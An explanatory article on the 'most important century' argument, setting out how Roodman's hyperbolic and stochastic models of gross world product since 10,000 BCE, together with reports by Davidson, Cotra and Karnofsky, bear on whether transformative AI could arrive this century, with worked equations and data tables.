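# The Most Important Century Argument from Long-Run Economic Growth

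## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The most important century argument from long-run economic growth is a case, based on economic history, for thinking that artificial intelligence could plausibly transform the world before 2100. For most of the past ten thousand years, the world economy grew too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. For the past century or so, it has grown by a few per cent a year. Over the whole period, growth has tended to speed up as the economy got bigger. If that pattern continued, growth in the coming decades would far exceed anything on record, and advanced AI is the most likely cause. Writers at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, worked the argument out in 2020 and 2021.

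### Measuring growth

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts it at $74 trillion for 2019, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. The growth rate is the percentage by which GWP rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long GWP takes to become twice as large. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the growth rate. The World Bank expects growth of 2.5% in 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, and at that rate GWP would double in about 28 years.

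Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. A steady 2.5% a year is exponential, though people often use the word for anything that rises fast. At that rate, GWP would be about six times as large in 2100 as it is now. In hyperbolic growth, which Roodman calls superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger (strictly, as a power of its size), so each doubling takes less time than the last. An equation of this kind reaches infinity at a definite date, called the explosion date. No real economy can do that, so anyone who uses such an equation has to decide how far to trust it.

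In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product above 30% a year, which would double the world economy in under three years. Karnofsky notes in *This Can't Go On* that annual global growth in recent generations has mostly stayed between slightly below zero and about 7%.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In an interview with Filan (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, quantified this as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. GWP would then grow by roughly 20–30% a year. Her definition depends only on output, so even very impressive AI would not qualify if the world economy kept growing at 3% a year.

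Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI as AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He considers explosive growth a likely consequence of such AI, whereas Cotra makes it part of the definition. On Cotra's definition, a well-supported forecast by economists of 3% growth until 2100 would also be a forecast of no transformative AI in that period.

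The last two terms, inside view and outside view, come from the psychology of judgement. An inside view is a forecast from the particulars of the case at hand, and an outside view is a forecast from the record of similar cases. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people forecast better when they add an outside view to their inside one. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), applies the distinction to the world economy. His inside view is roughly what a mainstream economist would expect. Population growth will slow from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100 even on the United Nations' high projection. Output per person in the United States has grown at a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Countries that grew faster, such as Japan, were catching up and then slowed. Together, these points suggest that world growth will settle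 at 2.5% a year or less.

Taking the outside view means setting those particulars aside and looking at how much growth has changed before. This usually leads to more sober predictions, as when a builder expects a project to run late because similar ones did, but here it leads to the wild answer. There is also less evidence than usual, because there is only one world economy and the "similar cases" are earlier periods in its history.

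### Who made the argument, and why a funder wanted it

People have been fitting a single accelerating curve to human history since at least 1960. That year, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population figures and, evidently as a joke, predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In 1993 Michael Kremer extended the population record back a million years and linked it to a theory of technological progress. In 2000 Robin Hanson studied economic output over a comparable span, but he described it as a series of separate exponential eras.

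Roodman took this up for Open Philanthropy in June 2020. He built a model with random shocks, fitted it to GWP since 10,000 BCE, and got a median explosion date of 2047. He published a plain-language account and a draft of the technical paper. The paper was posted to arXiv, a public archive for research papers, in May 2026. It is still dated June 2020 and its data stop at 2019, so the posting adds no newer evidence.

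In September 2020, Cotra (2020) published a forecast in *Draft report on AI timelines* that does not rely on economic history. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using the human brain and biological evolution as reference points, and then estimated when someone could afford that much. She put the probability of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100, but warned that her conclusions did not yet reflect her employer's institutional view.

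Davidson's June 2021 report responds to those numbers. He notes that they are high probabilities for an extraordinary claim, but concludes that economics gives no strong reason to think them too high. Karnofsky then brought these ideas together in *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes, in the summer of 2021. The series claims much more than the growth argument does. Karnofsky thinks there is a good chance that humans will stop being the main force in world events this century, and that whatever replaces them will fill the galaxy with stable civilisations lasting billions of years. Economic history has no bearing on the claim about the galaxy, but the series uses it to make "this century" sound less outlandish.

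Open Philanthropy wanted to know when transformative AI might arrive because it had to divide its money among causes that included criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and AI safety, and the case for AI safety depended on timing. Cotra told Filan that the most important threshold was whether one could make a good case that the probability of transformative AI within ten to twenty years was in the tens of per cent. If so, more of the money should go to AI risk. The funder could also be more selective about how to spend it, since it would have a fair idea of which institutions would build the technology and how the systems would work. If the plausible dates were 40 to 80 years away, she thought it would make more sense to work with high-school students, cultivate political parties and talk much less about AI.

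All four authors worked for one organisation with a practical stake in the answer, as Karnofsky tells his readers. But outsiders also saw the work, including the growth economist Charles Jones, who commented on both Roodman's paper and Davidson's report.

### The premises

The reasoning spread over these works comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Over ten millennia, the growth rate of the world economy has tended to rise with the economy's size.
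2. Projected forward, that pattern gives far faster growth this century.
3. The steady growth since about 1960 does not show that the pattern is over.
4. Advanced AI is the likeliest way such growth could come about.

Conclusion: transformative AI this century is plausible.

Premise 1 is a claim about the historical record. The growth rates and doubling times below follow from the GWP estimates in Roodman's technical paper.

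| Period | GWP at start and end (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.6 to 2.0 | 0.005% | about 15,000 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 2.0 to 78 | 0.07% | about 950 years |
| 1–1000 CE | 78 to 120 | 0.04% | about 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 120 to 274 | 0.17% | about 420 years |
| 1500–1820 | 274 to 741 | 0.31% | about 220 years |
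| 1820–1913 | 741 to 2,767 | 1.4% | about 49 years |
| 1913–1950 | 2,767 to 5,318 | 1.8% | about 39 years |
| 1950–2019 | 5,318 to 73,600 | 3.9% | about 18 years |

Growth did not speed up in every period, and was slower in the first millennium CE than in the five thousand years before it. The early figures are also rough. The entry for 10,000 BCE is an estimate of four million people multiplied by $400 a head, a standard figure for bare subsistence, and until about 1800 the series mostly reflects population estimates. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, two historians whose population estimates Roodman uses, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Still, growth rates change nearly a thousandfold from top to bottom of the table, which is too much for any reasonable correction to the ancient numbers to erase. The broad acceleration is about as well established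 as anything in this subject, but it is much less certain that it follows one smooth law tied to the size of the economy.

Davidson supports premise 2 with a quick extrapolation from Roodman's data, in which growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took thousands of years and the second about five hundred, so naively extending the trend would put the next one, from 3% to 30%, within a few decades.

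The gaps between the three crossing points are about 6,400 and 500 years. If the next gap shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 40 years, which would put 30% growth in the 1940s. Growth did not reach that rate. Three crossing points are a weak basis for a date, and Roodman's fit to the whole series gives a much later one. But the exercise shows that "projected forward" can mean several things, and that at least one simple projection has already failed.

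People can easily misunderstand each other about premise 3 because they call two different records steady. One is output per person in the frontier economy, the country with the most advanced technology and highest income, which can't grow by copying others. This is usually taken to be the United States, where output per person has grown about 2% a year for some 150 years. The other record is GWP, which also reflects population growth and poorer countries catching up. GWP growth kept rising well into the twentieth century, and it has fallen steadily further behind what Roodman's model predicts only since about 1960.

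Premise 3 claims only that a few generations of steady growth, in a history of ten thousand years that contains other pauses, don't prove that growth won't accelerate again. This is a fairly undemanding claim, because defending it doesn't require showing that acceleration will resume. Karnofsky suggests that the missing acceleration could be a "blip". Davidson is more guarded and treats both stagnation and explosive growth as plausible outcomes for the century.

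Premise 4 has a different kind of support. AI didn't exist for nearly all of the period the curve covers, so the curve can't show that AI comes next. The link to AI comes from the ideas feedback loop, a theory of why growth sped up that Davidson and Karnofsky both rely on. More ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in the richest countries in the late nineteenth century with the demographic transition, when people began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, then extra output could pay for more AI systems instead of supporting more people, and the loop would close again. Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series* argues that AI that automates science would restore this old process.

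The theory also explains why the argument needs such a technology. Human populations don't double every three years, so an economy that did so for long would need a substitute for human labour that people could produce much faster than they produce children. There are other candidates, such as the "digital people" Karnofsky discusses (conscious minds running as software), but AI is the only one that a large industry is trying to build.

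### A forecast or a reply

The same four premises can support two very different claims. The strong claim is that, because the curve has described the past well, 2047 is the best available estimate of when growth will explode and, by premise 4, a rough date for transformative AI. The weak claim is only that the world's present pace of change is a poor reason to rule out transformative AI this century, because that pace has changed enormously before. This answers the objection that the idea is absurd because the world doesn't change that fast.

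A forecast of 2047 depends on the particular curve being right. It also turns premise 3 into a positive claim that the slower growth of recent decades is a temporary deviation that will end soon. The reply depends on hardly any of this. Davidson points out that someone who distrusts every model of long-run growth can still notice that growth has risen a great deal over history and, for that reason alone, decline to rule out another rise. Because the reply assumes so little, it provides no date or probability. Someone who already gave transformative AI a one-in-three chance this century has no reason to change that estimate because of it.

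When Roodman writes in his abstract that the fit makes an explosion "all but inevitable", he means inevitable if the model is true, and he does not think it is. Without that qualification, the abstract could easily be mistaken for the strong version. In the plain-language account, he concludes that it would be "a mistake to laugh off or dismiss the predictions of infinity", and he takes them as a sign that the human future is unstable and could bring collapse as well as explosion. He later said that the projection should be "read loosely, as merely adding plausibility to an upswing in the next century".

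That remark appears in a footnote to Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, which takes the same position. He offers the growth record "more as a perspective on the 'burden of proof' than as a mainline forecast". He puts the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100, and says Cotra's work on computation is the main factor behind these forecasts.

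He does not always separate the two versions. In *This Can't Go On* he writes that an explosion would arguably be "right on trend", and in the burden-of-proof post he observes that the dates from Roodman's projection are not far from his own. Both remarks assume that the curve has some value as a forecast. Some readers treated it fully as one. In the discussion under *Draft report on AI timelines*, one commenter complained of people who averaged a date from Cotra's model with one from extrapolating GWP.

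## Why growth that rises with size reaches infinity at a finite date

The explosion date comes out of an equation that has no date in it. The equation only relates how fast the economy grows to how big it is:

growth rate = s·y^B

Here y is the size of the economy, s is a positive constant that sets the general pace, and B is the scale effect, the exponent that determines how strongly growth rises with size. When B is 1, an economy that doubles in size doubles its growth rate. When B is 0.55, which is Roodman's estimate for GWP since 10,000 BCE, a doubling in size raises the growth rate by 46%, for example from 3% to 4.4%. When B is 0, the growth rate does not depend on size.

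Roodman retells an argument by von Foerster and his colleagues against assuming that B is 0. If two populations each grow at 3% a year, their combined total also grows at 3%, so exponential growth doesn't require people to interact. But people copy each other's inventions, which raises B, and compete for the same land, which lowers it. If B is 0.55, splitting the world economy into two isolated halves would cut growth in each half from 3% to about 2%.

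### Solving the equation

The growth rate is the yearly increase in output divided by output. Multiplying both sides of the equation by y therefore gives the increase itself, written dy/dt:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

When B = 0, the equation becomes dy/dt = s·y, and its solution is the exponential y = y₀·e^(st), where y₀ is the starting size, t is the number of years and e is about 2.718. Output eventually exceeds any given level, but it is finite at every date.

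For B above 0, the trick is to stop following y and follow x = y^(−B) instead, which is 1 divided by y^B. As the economy grows, x shrinks, and x = 0 corresponds to infinite output. The chain rule of calculus gives the speed at which x changes:

dx/dt = −B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt = −B·y^(−B−1)·s·y^(1+B) = −sB

The powers of y cancel, so x falls by the same amount every year. Anything that starts above zero and falls at a steady rate hits zero at a definite time. Here x starts at y₀^(−B) and loses sB a year, so it gets to zero after y₀^(−B)/(sB) years. The starting growth rate, g, is s·y₀^B, which simplifies the answer to

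years until the explosion = 1/(B × g)

The constant s has dropped out, and so has the size of the economy. All anyone needs is the scale effect and the current growth rate. Turning x back into y gives output at any earlier moment:

y = (sB × years left)^(−1/B)

### An example by hand

Suppose an economy of size 1 is growing at 3% a year and B is 0.55. Then x starts at 1 and falls by 0.55 × 0.03 = 0.0165 a year, so it reaches zero after 1/0.0165 = 60.6 years.

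Infinitely many doublings of output fit into 61 years because each takes about 68% as long as the one before. The first doubling is complete when x has fallen to 2^(−0.55), or 0.683, which takes 19.2 years. The next doublings take 13.1 years, 9.0, 6.1, 4.2 and so on. This infinite series sums to 19.2/(1 − 0.683), which is again 60.6 years.

The table compares this path with an exponential one that also starts at 3% growth. Each growth rate is the rate at that moment, with continuous compounding.

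| Years from start | Output, exponential | Output, hyperbolic | Growth rate, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4.5% |
| 40 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 8.8% |
| 50 | 4.5 | 24 | 17% |
| 55 | 5.2 | 76 | 32% |
| 60 | 6.0 | 4,300 | 300% |
| 60.6 | 6.2 | infinite | infinite |

After twenty years the two economies differ by about 14%, which is not much given how rough estimates of world output are. Nearly all of the divergence comes in the last decade. Growth passes 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, only about six years before the end. Roodman quotes the economist Robert Solow's joke about this, that exceeding any bound "before Christmas" is quite different from exceeding it eventually.

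Counting 61 years from 2019 gives 2080 rather than 2047, and the difference comes from the growth rate. With B = 0.55, the formula puts the explosion in 2047, 28 years after 2019, only if growth is already about 6.5% a year. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of just 3.7% a year. With the World Bank's 2.5% for 2026, the formula gives 73 years, or about 2099.

If growth stays at 3%, the formula always gives 61 years until the explosion, so the predicted date moves a year later every year. The wait gets shorter only if growth speeds up.

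### What the sign of B settles and what its size settles

At 3% growth, the explosion is 33 years away if B is 1, 333 years away if B is 0.1, and about 3,300 years away if B is 0.01. Any B above 0 gives a finite date, because x falls steadily to zero. If B is below 0, growth slows as the economy gets bigger. With a B of −0.5, output eventually grows with the square of time and never becomes infinite. Growth is exponential only when B is exactly 0.

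The sign of B determines whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date, and the size of B and the current growth rate determine when. Even conclusive proof that B is positive would therefore not be enough reason to expect an explosion this millennium, let alone this century.

The rule about the sign holds only for this exact equation. In a fuller version, Roodman subtracts depreciation at a constant rate to account for the knowledge and equipment a society loses. An economy that starts out too small then loses more than it adds and shrinks forever, even though B is positive, while a slightly larger one explodes. He shows something similar in a simulation with several inputs, which starts with a population of 1 and much smaller stocks of technology, capital and skills. When those stocks start at 0.03117, the economy explodes around the year 1800, and when they start at 0.03107, it never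 takes off. Depreciation hardly matters for the modern world, because his fit to a million years of data puts the loss at about 0.004% a year, which is tiny next to growth of 3%.

The assumption that growth rises with a power of size matters because growth can speed up forever without reaching infinity. In a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, growth depends on the logarithms of population and technology, which rise much more slowly than powers do. The result is a double exponential (an exponential whose exponent is itself growing exponentially). In the simplest case, successive doubling times eventually shrink roughly like 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on. Those fractions shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite, so the doublings never pile up at a finite date. When Michael Kremer adapted Lee's model in 1993, he went back to a power of size, which, as Roodman points out, restored the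 possibility of a finite date. A few dozen rough observations may well not be enough to tell the two kinds of curve apart.

### Why the chart is a straight line

The most persuasive picture in this literature is Roodman's chart, on which twelve thousand years of GWP lie close to a straight line. On ordinary axes, the series looks like a hockey stick. Roodman first puts output on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion are evenly spaced. Exponential growth would be a straight line on this scale, but the data still bend upwards. He then puts time on a logarithmic scale too, counting backwards from 2047, so that 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before that date are evenly spaced. This makes the data nearly straight, whereas exponential growth would now curve.

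Taking logarithms of the solution above shows why:

log y = constant − (1/B) × log(years left)

That is the equation of a straight line with steepness 1/B. With B = 0.55, output rises about 66-fold each time the years left fall by a factor of ten. A logarithmic scale has no zero, so the line can extend forever without reaching 2047, when the years left would be zero. Roodman follows this line to get GWP of $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later.

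On these axes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like what he calls "gentle ripples". This is partly because the line already includes acceleration, so a revolution shows up only where growth sped up by more than the line predicts. The vertical scale also covers a 46,000-fold increase, so a year in which GWP was double the line's prediction would sit above the line by only about a fifteenth of the chart's height.

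Growth rates fit the line less well than output does. On a line with B = 0.55 that ends in 2047, average growth should have roughly doubled between 1500–1820 and 1820–1913, from 0.5% to 1.0% a year. In the GWP estimates, it more than quadrupled, from 0.3% to 1.4%. The mismatch is larger in the agricultural case. Growth should have slightly more than doubled between 10,000–5000 BCE and the next five thousand years, but in the estimates it rose about sixteenfold, though figures that old are not very reliable. The chart shows that output never moved very far from the line relative to its size, but it is poor evidence that growth sped up smoothly.

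### Choosing the date before drawing the axis

To draw a scale of "years before the explosion", you first have to pick the year of the explosion. Davidson illustrates the spacing by counting back from 2050. On that scale, 2000, 1950, 1850, 1650 and 1250 are equally far apart, although the first gap covers 50 years and the last covers 400.

The choice of end date barely moves the ancient observations on the chart, but it moves the recent ones a lot. The year 10,000 BCE is about 12,000 years before either 2047 or 2100, while 2019 is 28 years before 2047 and 81 years before 2100, which are far apart on a logarithmic scale. Someone looking for a straight line can therefore adjust the date until the recent points, which bear most on the future, fit the line. With 2047 as the end date, the 69 years from 1950 to 2019 take up a fifth of the chart's width, and the ten thousand years before the Common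 Era take up less than a third.

Roodman took 2047 from his stochastic model, where it is the median date, rather than picking it by eye. In the technical paper he draws much the same chart with 2050 instead. But the straightness of the line doesn't independently confirm the date, because he used the date to construct the axis.

Roodman suspects that von Foerster's group chose the date first in 1960, somewhat informally, because fitting all the numbers in the equation at once would have been hard in the age of the slide rule. Once the date is fixed, the remaining numbers can be found by fitting a straight line. The group's date, Friday 13 November 2026, falls on von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

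That margin assumed that the equation was right. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the 1960 curve and suggests trying a doomsday around 2100. The curve then still fits the population data reasonably well if the line's steepness rises from about 1 to 1.17, which means lowering B from about 1 to 0.85. A later date and a weaker scale effect can largely offset each other. This fit is judged only by eye, which is also how the original chart persuaded people.

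The day has now passed, and the world's population is a little above 8 billion. According to the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, the equation's projections were fairly accurate through the 1980s and only began to falter around 1993. So a curve of this kind can give good predictions for three decades and still be wrong about the long-run outcome.

One way to avoid the problem is to leave dates off the axis and compare growth directly with size, as the original equation does. In 1993, Kremer estimated how the population growth rate depended on the number of people alive, and got a B of 1.22 for the period up to 1960. With this approach, an explosion date is calculated afterwards.

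Davidson's tenfold steps in the growth rate, from 0.03% to 0.3% and then to 3%, can also be understood without a special axis. On a hyperbola, the growth rate at any moment is 1/(B × years left), so when growth is ten times as fast, a tenth of the time is left, whatever B is. With B = 0.55, those two steps should take about 5,500 and 550 years, and the next one, to 30%, should take about 55. The first two took about 6,400 and 500 years, which is surprisingly close for such a simple calculation.

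But a hyperbola on which growth passes 3% when GWP growth did, shortly after 1900, reaches infinity in the 1960s. Another hyperbola with the same B, and therefore the same shape and scale effect, reaches infinity about eighty years later, in 2047, and its growth doesn't reach 3% until 1986.

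## Roodman's stochastic model and the 2047 median

Roodman added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation and fitted it to twelve thousand years of world output. A model with random shocks, called a stochastic model, gives a probability distribution over possible paths instead of a single forecast. In Roodman's model, half of the paths reach infinity by 2047.

### The data

The main series has 36 values of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019, 24 of them from before 1800. Each value is estimated population multiplied by estimated average income. Roodman took the population figures from McEvedy and Jones up to 1400, and from the economic historian Angus Maddison and the United Nations after that. He modeled GWP rather than population because he considers output a better indicator of how much a society can innovate.

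Income is harder to estimate. Maddison had world figures for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and more frequent ones after that. The subsistence figure of $400 a head for 10,000 BCE is also Maddison's. Roodman filled in the other early dates by assuming that income changed in proportion to population on a logarithmic scale. On these estimates, average income took nearly twelve thousand years to rise from $400 to $712, its level in 1820, and then reached $9,663 by 2019.

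This way of filling gaps probably produces at least one mistake. Because world population fell between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, estimated average income also falls, from $551 to $541. But historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the plague.

HYDE, a database built for climate modelling, gives its population figures a margin of error of ±100% for 10,000 BCE and ±75% for 1 CE, compared with ±5% for 1900. Published estimates of early world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but that is largely because later authors copied or adjusted earlier estimates.

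Roodman used HYDE's margins to give older observations less weight. If h is the margin as a fraction, the weight is 1/(1 + 2h²). An observation from 10,000 BCE therefore counts a third as much as a modern one, an observation from 1 CE a little under half as much, and one from 1700 almost 90% as much. He did not use HYDE's population figures because many of them are interpolations between older estimates, and treating those as real observations would make the record look better documented than it is.

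### Why the model has shocks

The smooth hyperbola gives a single path for history and leaves out shocks such as the fall of Rome, the Black Death or a financial crisis. Shocks matter more when the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. In an exponential economy, a plague that cuts output by a fifth leaves it a fifth below its old path. In a hyperbolic economy, the smaller output also slows growth, so the gap keeps widening. The gains from lucky events compound in the same way. Roodman suggests imagining that, in a simulated history that takes off early, someone invented the wheel a thousand years sooner.

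The observations are also very unevenly spaced. The first two are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. When Kremer estimated B in 1993, he related the growth rate between each pair of observations to population at the start, and gave every observation the same kind of random error. This is inconsistent because if such errors struck every five years, each would affect the growth that followed, and the total error over ten years would have a different distribution from the one Kremer assumed. Roodman avoided the problem by using stochastic calculus to model shocks as arriving continuously, so the same rule applies to any interval, whether a decade or five millennia.

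To see how much this helps, Roodman simulated histories from his own model with B set at 0.552, sampled each one at 36 dates spaced like the real ones, and tried to recover B. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 with Kremer's method and 0.05 with his own, which was also almost exactly right on average. Because he generated the histories with his own equation, the test shows that his method is more precise if the equation is correct, but does not show whether it is correct.

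Roodman also hoped that a stochastic model would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, because bad luck could hold some paths back forever. If the model also fitted the past, its predictions would then be easier to believe. When he fitted it to the data, it did not give this result.

### The equation

Roodman's equation has the growth term of the smooth hyperbola, a term for depreciation and a random term:

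dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is GWP in billions of 1990 dollars, and dY is its change over a very short time, dt. The first term, s·Y^(1+B), comes from the smooth hyperbola. The second, δ·Y, is depreciation at a constant rate, where a negative δ means a loss.

The last term contains the shocks. Here dW is a step in a Wiener process, a random walk that moves at every instant, and σ sets the strength of the shocks. The steps average zero, and over t years they typically add up to about √t in either direction. The combined shocks over a century are therefore typically ten times as large as those over a year, while steady growth would add up to a hundred times as much.

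The quantity under the square root is the product of Y and Y^(1+B), the powers of output in the first two terms. Dividing the square root by Y shows that the typical shock, as a percentage of output, is proportional to Y^(B/2). So shocks get larger in percentage terms as the economy grows, but the growth rate, which is proportional to Y^B, rises faster.

In Roodman's preferred fit, s is 0.000147, B is 0.552, δ is −0.0000337 and σ is 0.00457. Putting actual GWP into the equation with these values gives the following rates.

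| Year | GWP (1990 dollars) | Expected growth in a year | Typical shock in a year (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 billion | 0.016% | 0.5% |
| 1 CE | 78 billion | 0.16% | 1.5% |
| 1820 | 741 billion | 0.56% | 2.8% |
| 1950 | 5.3 trillion | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 2019 | 73.6 trillion | 7.1% | 10% |

At the start, a typical shock is more than thirty times as large as a year's expected growth, so luck largely determines when an economy takes off. In Roodman's plot of twenty simulated histories, one explodes by 3000 BCE, while others haven't by 5000 CE. By 2019, shocks are only slightly larger than expected growth, and the range of possible explosion dates is much narrower.

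The bottom row doesn't look much like the actual world economy. With expected growth of 7.1% and a typical shock of 10%, GWP would shrink in about one year in four. In Roodman's annual figures from 1950 to 2019, growth stays between −0.7% and 7.3%, and output falls only in 2009. He chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misrepresent how random economic history has been.

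### The substitution that makes it solvable

On the smooth hyperbola, the quantity y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero when output becomes infinite. The same substitution, X = Y^(−B), also works here. The ordinary chain rule is no longer enough, because random ups and downs in Y don't cancel out when converted to a curved scale. Itô's version of the rule has an extra term for this:

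dX = f′(Y)·dY + ½·f″(Y)·(dY)²

Here f(Y) is Y^(−B). Its first derivative is −B·Y^(−B−1), and its second derivative is B(B+1)·Y^(−B−2). In Itô's calculus (dW)² equals dt, and every other product of two tiny steps is zero, so (dY)² is σ²·Y^(2+B)·dt. When all of this goes into the rule, most of the powers of Y cancel:

dX = (−δB·X − sB + ½σ²B(B+1))·dt + σB·√X·dW

(The last term really comes out negative, but a random walk is as likely to go up as down, so the sign makes no difference.)

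X still has the steady downward drift of sB a year. In the preferred fit, the term ½σ²B(B+1), which comes from the shocks, offsets about 11% of that drift. As a result, the shocks delay the median explosion by about two years relative to a smooth path with the same s and B. The depreciation term is tiny. The random term contains √X, so the shocks to X shrink toward zero as X approaches zero.

Mathematicians already knew this equation well. Grouping the constants turns it into

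dX = (b·X + c)·dt + √(2a·X)·dW

which William Feller solved in 1951. John Cox, Jonathan Ingersoll and Stephen Ross later used it in finance to model interest rates, and it now goes by the name of the Feller process or the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross process. The cancellation depends on the particular form of the random term. With almost any other form, Roodman could not have got back to Feller's equation.

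Because X follows a known process, there is a formula for the probability of every later value of X, given its current value. Converting X back into Y gives a corresponding formula for GWP. For example, given output of $120 billion in 1000 CE, the formula gives the relative probability of every possible output in 1100, including the $164 billion in the data.

Roodman could then estimate s, B, δ and σ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the actual record most probable. For any trial values, the formula gives the probability of each observation given the one before it. A computer combines these probabilities, using the weights for older data, and searches for the values that maximize the result. The first observation has nothing before it, so 36 values of GWP leave 35 observations to fit.

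Roodman still had to decide what happens when X reaches zero and output becomes infinite. He tried one version of the process in which output then stays infinite and another in which it immediately returns to finite values. The first fitted better in every series he reports.

### Four samples and four dates

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. Two of them begin in 1 million BCE, which adds three observations based on the ecologist Edward Deevey's very rough population estimates. The four versions also differ in whether they include every year after 1950 or only one year per decade plus 2019. The figures in brackets are standard errors.

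| Sample | Observations fitted | B | Median explosion date | Probability of never exploding, starting from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 100 | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9 years) | 5 × 10^−139 |
| From 1 million BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 38 | 0.630 (0.041) | 2041 (7 years) | 7 × 10^−44 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 97 | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14 years) | 4 × 10^−154 |
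| From 10,000 BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 35 | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8 years) | 8 × 10^−70 |

Roodman "mildly" prefers the last version. He leaves out the oldest data because humans developed language 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, and before then a new way of making handaxes may have spread no faster than the descendants of its inventors. The same parameter values may therefore not fit both eras.

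He leaves out most of the annual data for a more technical reason. In his model, future growth depends only on current GWP. But real economies may fluctuate around a trend, so that a boom in one year leads to slower growth in the next. Annual data would then make growth appear to rise less with GWP than it does in the long run, which would bias B downwards.

Both reasons are sensible, but the second has a large effect on the date. For the series from 10,000 BCE, using one observation per decade instead of one per year moves the predicted explosion 26 years earlier. Roodman points out that if the model were correct, the spacing of the observations would need no adjustment. The 26-year difference is therefore a sign that the equation leaves out something about the modern economy.

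He also checked where the observations fall within the predicted distributions. If the model is right, about a tenth of them should fall in the lowest tenth of the predicted range of probability, a tenth in the next, and so on, and where one falls should not depend on where the previous one fell. The fits with annual data fail both tests. The preferred fit passes the first, though perhaps only because it has so few observations, and fails the second. Its errors come in runs, including a long one since 1960 in which growth has fallen increasingly short of the predictions.

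The model's visual fit is better than these tests suggest. Roodman simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and actual GWP stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. He calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen, but jokes that this distinction is worth little. The simulated histories vary widely, though, and he chose the parameters to match the same GWP record. The median simulation reaches infinite output in 1527, so more than half of them reach it before the present.

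All four fits also reject exponential growth, but the exponential model tested assumes a single expected growth rate from the Stone Age to the present, which few people would defend. The test doesn't compare Roodman's model with one in which the growth rate rose for millennia and then levelled off, which is the more important alternative for predicting this century.

### Changing the data

The ancient figures are weak, and errors in them could determine the result. To check this, Roodman reran his preferred fit with GWP scaled down by an amount that depends on each figure's margin of error, so that the figure for 10,000 BCE fell by almost two-thirds and modern ones hardly changed. He then scaled the figures up in the same way, which made the oldest one 2.7 times as large. He also tried a different GWP series and applied the model to population and income separately. All the fits in the table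 begin in 10,000 BCE and use one observation per decade after 1950, where the series allows it.

| Data | B | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred GWP series | 0.552 | 2047 |
| Early GWP scaled down | 0.492 | 2050 |
| Early GWP scaled up | 0.616 | 2043 |
| Preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 0.595 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, stopping in 2000 | 0.517 | 2022 |
| World population | 0.558 | 2175 |
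| World income per head | 1.699 | 2028 |
| French income per head | 0.945 | 2065 |

The two scaling tests move the date by only three or four years. They cover errors that make all the early estimates too high or too low together, but not errors that vary from one date to the next, such as estimates that are too high for 1 CE but too low for 1000 CE. Still, the date depends much more on the modern data than on whether the economy of 10,000 BCE was worth $0.6 billion or $4 billion.

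In 1998, the economist Brad De Long published the first GWP series covering a million years. He estimated early incomes from the relationship between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Roodman doubts that this relationship also held in earlier times, when food supply kept most people near subsistence. De Long's series sometimes moves in the opposite direction from Maddison's. Between 1 and 1000 CE, average income rises from $404 to $494 in De Long's series and falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's. De Long's series stops in 2000, so Roodman cut his own off there too to compare them fairly. With both series ending in 2000, switching to De Long's data moves the median nine years earlier, to 2022.

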